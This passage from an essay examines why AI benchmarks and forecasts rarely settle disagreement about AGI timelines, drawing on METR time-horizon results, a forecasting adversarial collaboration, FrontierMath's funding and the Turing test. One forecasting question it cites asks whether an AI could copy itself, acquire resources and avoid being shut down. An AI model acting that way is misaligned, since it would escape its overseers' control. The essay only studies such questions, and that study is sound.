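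METR had already warned that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, in that they are self-contained and a computer can score them. It also expected horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against extrapolating METR's curve to all work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

The November update did include tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when Hong (2026) tested six models on its own office work. None met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee, though two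 topped its capabilities index. A forecaster like B would say this is why they never gave the other scores much weight.

### Searching for questions that would change minds

People who know they would interpret one result differently can look for another that they would interpret the same way. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to do this in the spring of 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters.

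The two groups spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments, discussing them and proposing questions that would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants said how likely each answer was and how that answer would change their estimate of the risk. The institute could then calculate how much to expect each question to narrow the disagreement, much as A and B could have done before their test.

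By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the median skeptic at 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved far toward the other. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' answers, settling that question would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

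The groups had fairly similar expectations for the years up to 2030, so their predictions differed on few short-term results. They disagreed more about what would happen after that, and about how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

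The sample was small, and the institute had picked people because they disagreed. They were also forecasting a catastrophe, which depends on much more than when AGI arrives. A shared test might produce more agreement on the narrower question of dates. But these participants had time, goodwill and practice at forecasting, and they still could not find a near-term question that would resolve much of their disagreement.

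### What AI 2027 and its critics agreed on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They argued that AI would take decades to change the world and that people would remain in control. *AI 2027* described AI that automates its own research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement of what they agreed on.

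They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were deployed in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive in that decade, that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, and that AI might still regularly fail at everyday tasks.

More benchmark records have not settled the argument because the two sides agree about benchmarks. If both sides think a result is almost certain, neither should change its mind when it happens. The statement narrowed the dispute to when strong AGI will arrive, if it does, and how quickly people will deploy it. It did not include a test that both sides accepted as a sign that strong AGI was near.

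They found it easier to agree about policy, where people can support watching for something without agreeing on how likely it is. Both sides wanted companies to be more transparent and governments to get better at tracking AI, and both thought a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be bad.

### One report and several conclusions

On November 5, 2026, METR published a different kind of shared evidence, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Five days later, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls METR's report the biggest single reason.

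METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. It would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speedup in November had been under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

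They now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

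This is the clearest case of forecasts converging after new evidence, but it is also where convergence should be easiest, because the forecasters work together, share a model and use the same definitions. They had also written down how unlikely they thought such an acceleration was, so they could not easily explain it away. Even so, their main model, restricted to scenarios that fit the new estimate, gave February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while an extrapolation from how much employees at AI companies said AI helped them gave mid-2028.

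Other readers see less of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. These readers therefore have to update on METR's opinion, much as Ben learned from Ann's number without seeing what she saw. This works only for readers who trust METR's judgment and know roughly how it reached its conclusion.

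Accepting the report can change a reader's forecasts more on some questions than on others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. He also points out that people who doubt AI caused the recent acceleration need another explanation for it. If the explanation is that research has become more productive, that is also a reason to expect faster progress once AI does more of the research.

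### Scoring past forecasts

Benchmarks can also help by showing whose forecasts to trust. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd expected more progress than most people did, but one of his forecasts was also too low. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July.

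Forecasters made similar mistakes before ChatGPT. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest to predict AI benchmark scores one year ahead. On MATH, a set of high school competition problems, the forecasters expected the best score to be about 13 percent, but it was 50 percent.

These records are good evidence that people who expect slow progress on benchmarks should revise their forecasts, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. B expected the system to pass and so would have done well in a contest to predict test scores, yet B puts the chance of AGI soon at only 22 percent. A scoring exercise would need questions on which A and B disagree, such as how much of a company's research AI will do without help. Company leaders' better record also covers only a year and a half of fast progress, so we can't tell from it whether they would notice a slowdown.

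### When scores reach the ceiling

Benchmarks eventually saturate. MMLU, which Hendrycks and others released in 2020, was the standard test of a language model's knowledge for several years. It has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. Guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-3 scored about 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86 percent in March 2023, and later models clustered around 90 percent. A 2024 review estimated that 6.5 percent of the questions contained errors, so small differences between the top scores meant very little.

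In early 2025, *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting* (Piper, 2025) listed MMLU, the science test GPQA and the first version of ARC as tests that AI was saturating or exceeding. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, estimate that a leading benchmark usually lasts less than two years, which is too short to track a forecast about the 2030s.

METR's time horizon was supposed to last longer because it has no maximum score, but METR still needs tasks that are hard enough. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that could support expectations of either slow or fast progress. METR has since added much longer tasks, but paying people to spend weeks on a task is expensive, so it has to rely more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

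Another solution is to put easy and hard tests on a single scale, as Epoch AI's index and *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) do. When models approach the maximum score on one benchmark, a new one can then replace it. This has worked well for following trends, though no point on the scale marks AGI.

### Training on the test

A high score is also misleading if the questions were in the training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark for grade-school mathematics. Some model families did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, so memorization did not explain their high scores.

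Evaluators have tried keeping questions secret and replacing them often. ARC Prize keeps some games private, and METR refuses to run its private tasks through any service that keeps the data. LiveBench, a benchmark that began in 2024, regularly gets new questions based on recent material. Sarma and colleagues recommend generating questions at test time.

These measures prevent memorization better than they prevent practice. A developer who knows the type of question can train on thousands of similar ones without seeing the real test, and B's 0.8 already reflects that. Keeping questions secret also stops outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

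### Who pays for the test

FrontierMath shows how a benchmark's ownership can affect its credibility. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25 percent, when no earlier model had scored above 2 percent. Most people learned only afterward that OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to develop the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 percent, though both the model and the set of problems had changed.

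There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, and the much higher scores in 2026 suggest that the progress was real. But the arrangement gave skeptics a reason to discount the result, which is a problem if the benchmark is meant to persuade them. Epoch AI responded by creating a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. Epoch can then compare a model's scores on this set with its scores on the problems OpenAI had.

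Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to pay for evaluation outside the companies. Independent funding would remove the conflict of interest, but evaluators would still need the companies' cooperation to study unreleased models and internal work. METR, for example, could not publish the evidence Anthropic had redacted, though it was free to report the redaction.

Independent panels might help where no computer can score the work. METR's staff acted as a small panel when they judged evaluations that models had designed. But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will judge as well as how the technology will develop, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their panel before it gave a verdict.

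### The Turing test and the meaning of a pass

For decades, the Turing test was the closest thing AI had to a shared benchmark, but when GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, hardly anyone moved their AGI forecast earlier as a result. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The 2025 conversations also lasted five minutes, and when researchers had told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people.

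The Turing test lost its authority partly because people had never agreed on the rules. Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor did agree on them, in a $20,000 bet in 2002. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine has to fool at least two judges and rank as high on average as at least two of the people. The 2025 result could not settle the bet because its conversations were far too short. Having agreed to these rules, neither man could plausibly change the standard to suit himself.

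Their rules determine who wins the money, but they don't commit anyone else to a view about what a pass would mean. Forecasters could make that commitment by publishing conditional forecasts along with the threshold, as A and B could have done with their 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did this for catastrophe. AGI forecasters have done it much less, although many publish a date and some a full probability distribution.

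Sarma and colleagues propose two thresholds that could serve as a start. They say that forecasts of a distant AGI would need revising if AI could complete software projects of several weeks alone, or if it automated more than half of AI research. At its current pace, METR's 50 percent horizon would pass two working weeks in about March 2027. One forecaster might treat that as meeting the first threshold, while another might insist on real projects and an 80 percent success rate, so they have a few months to specify which they mean.
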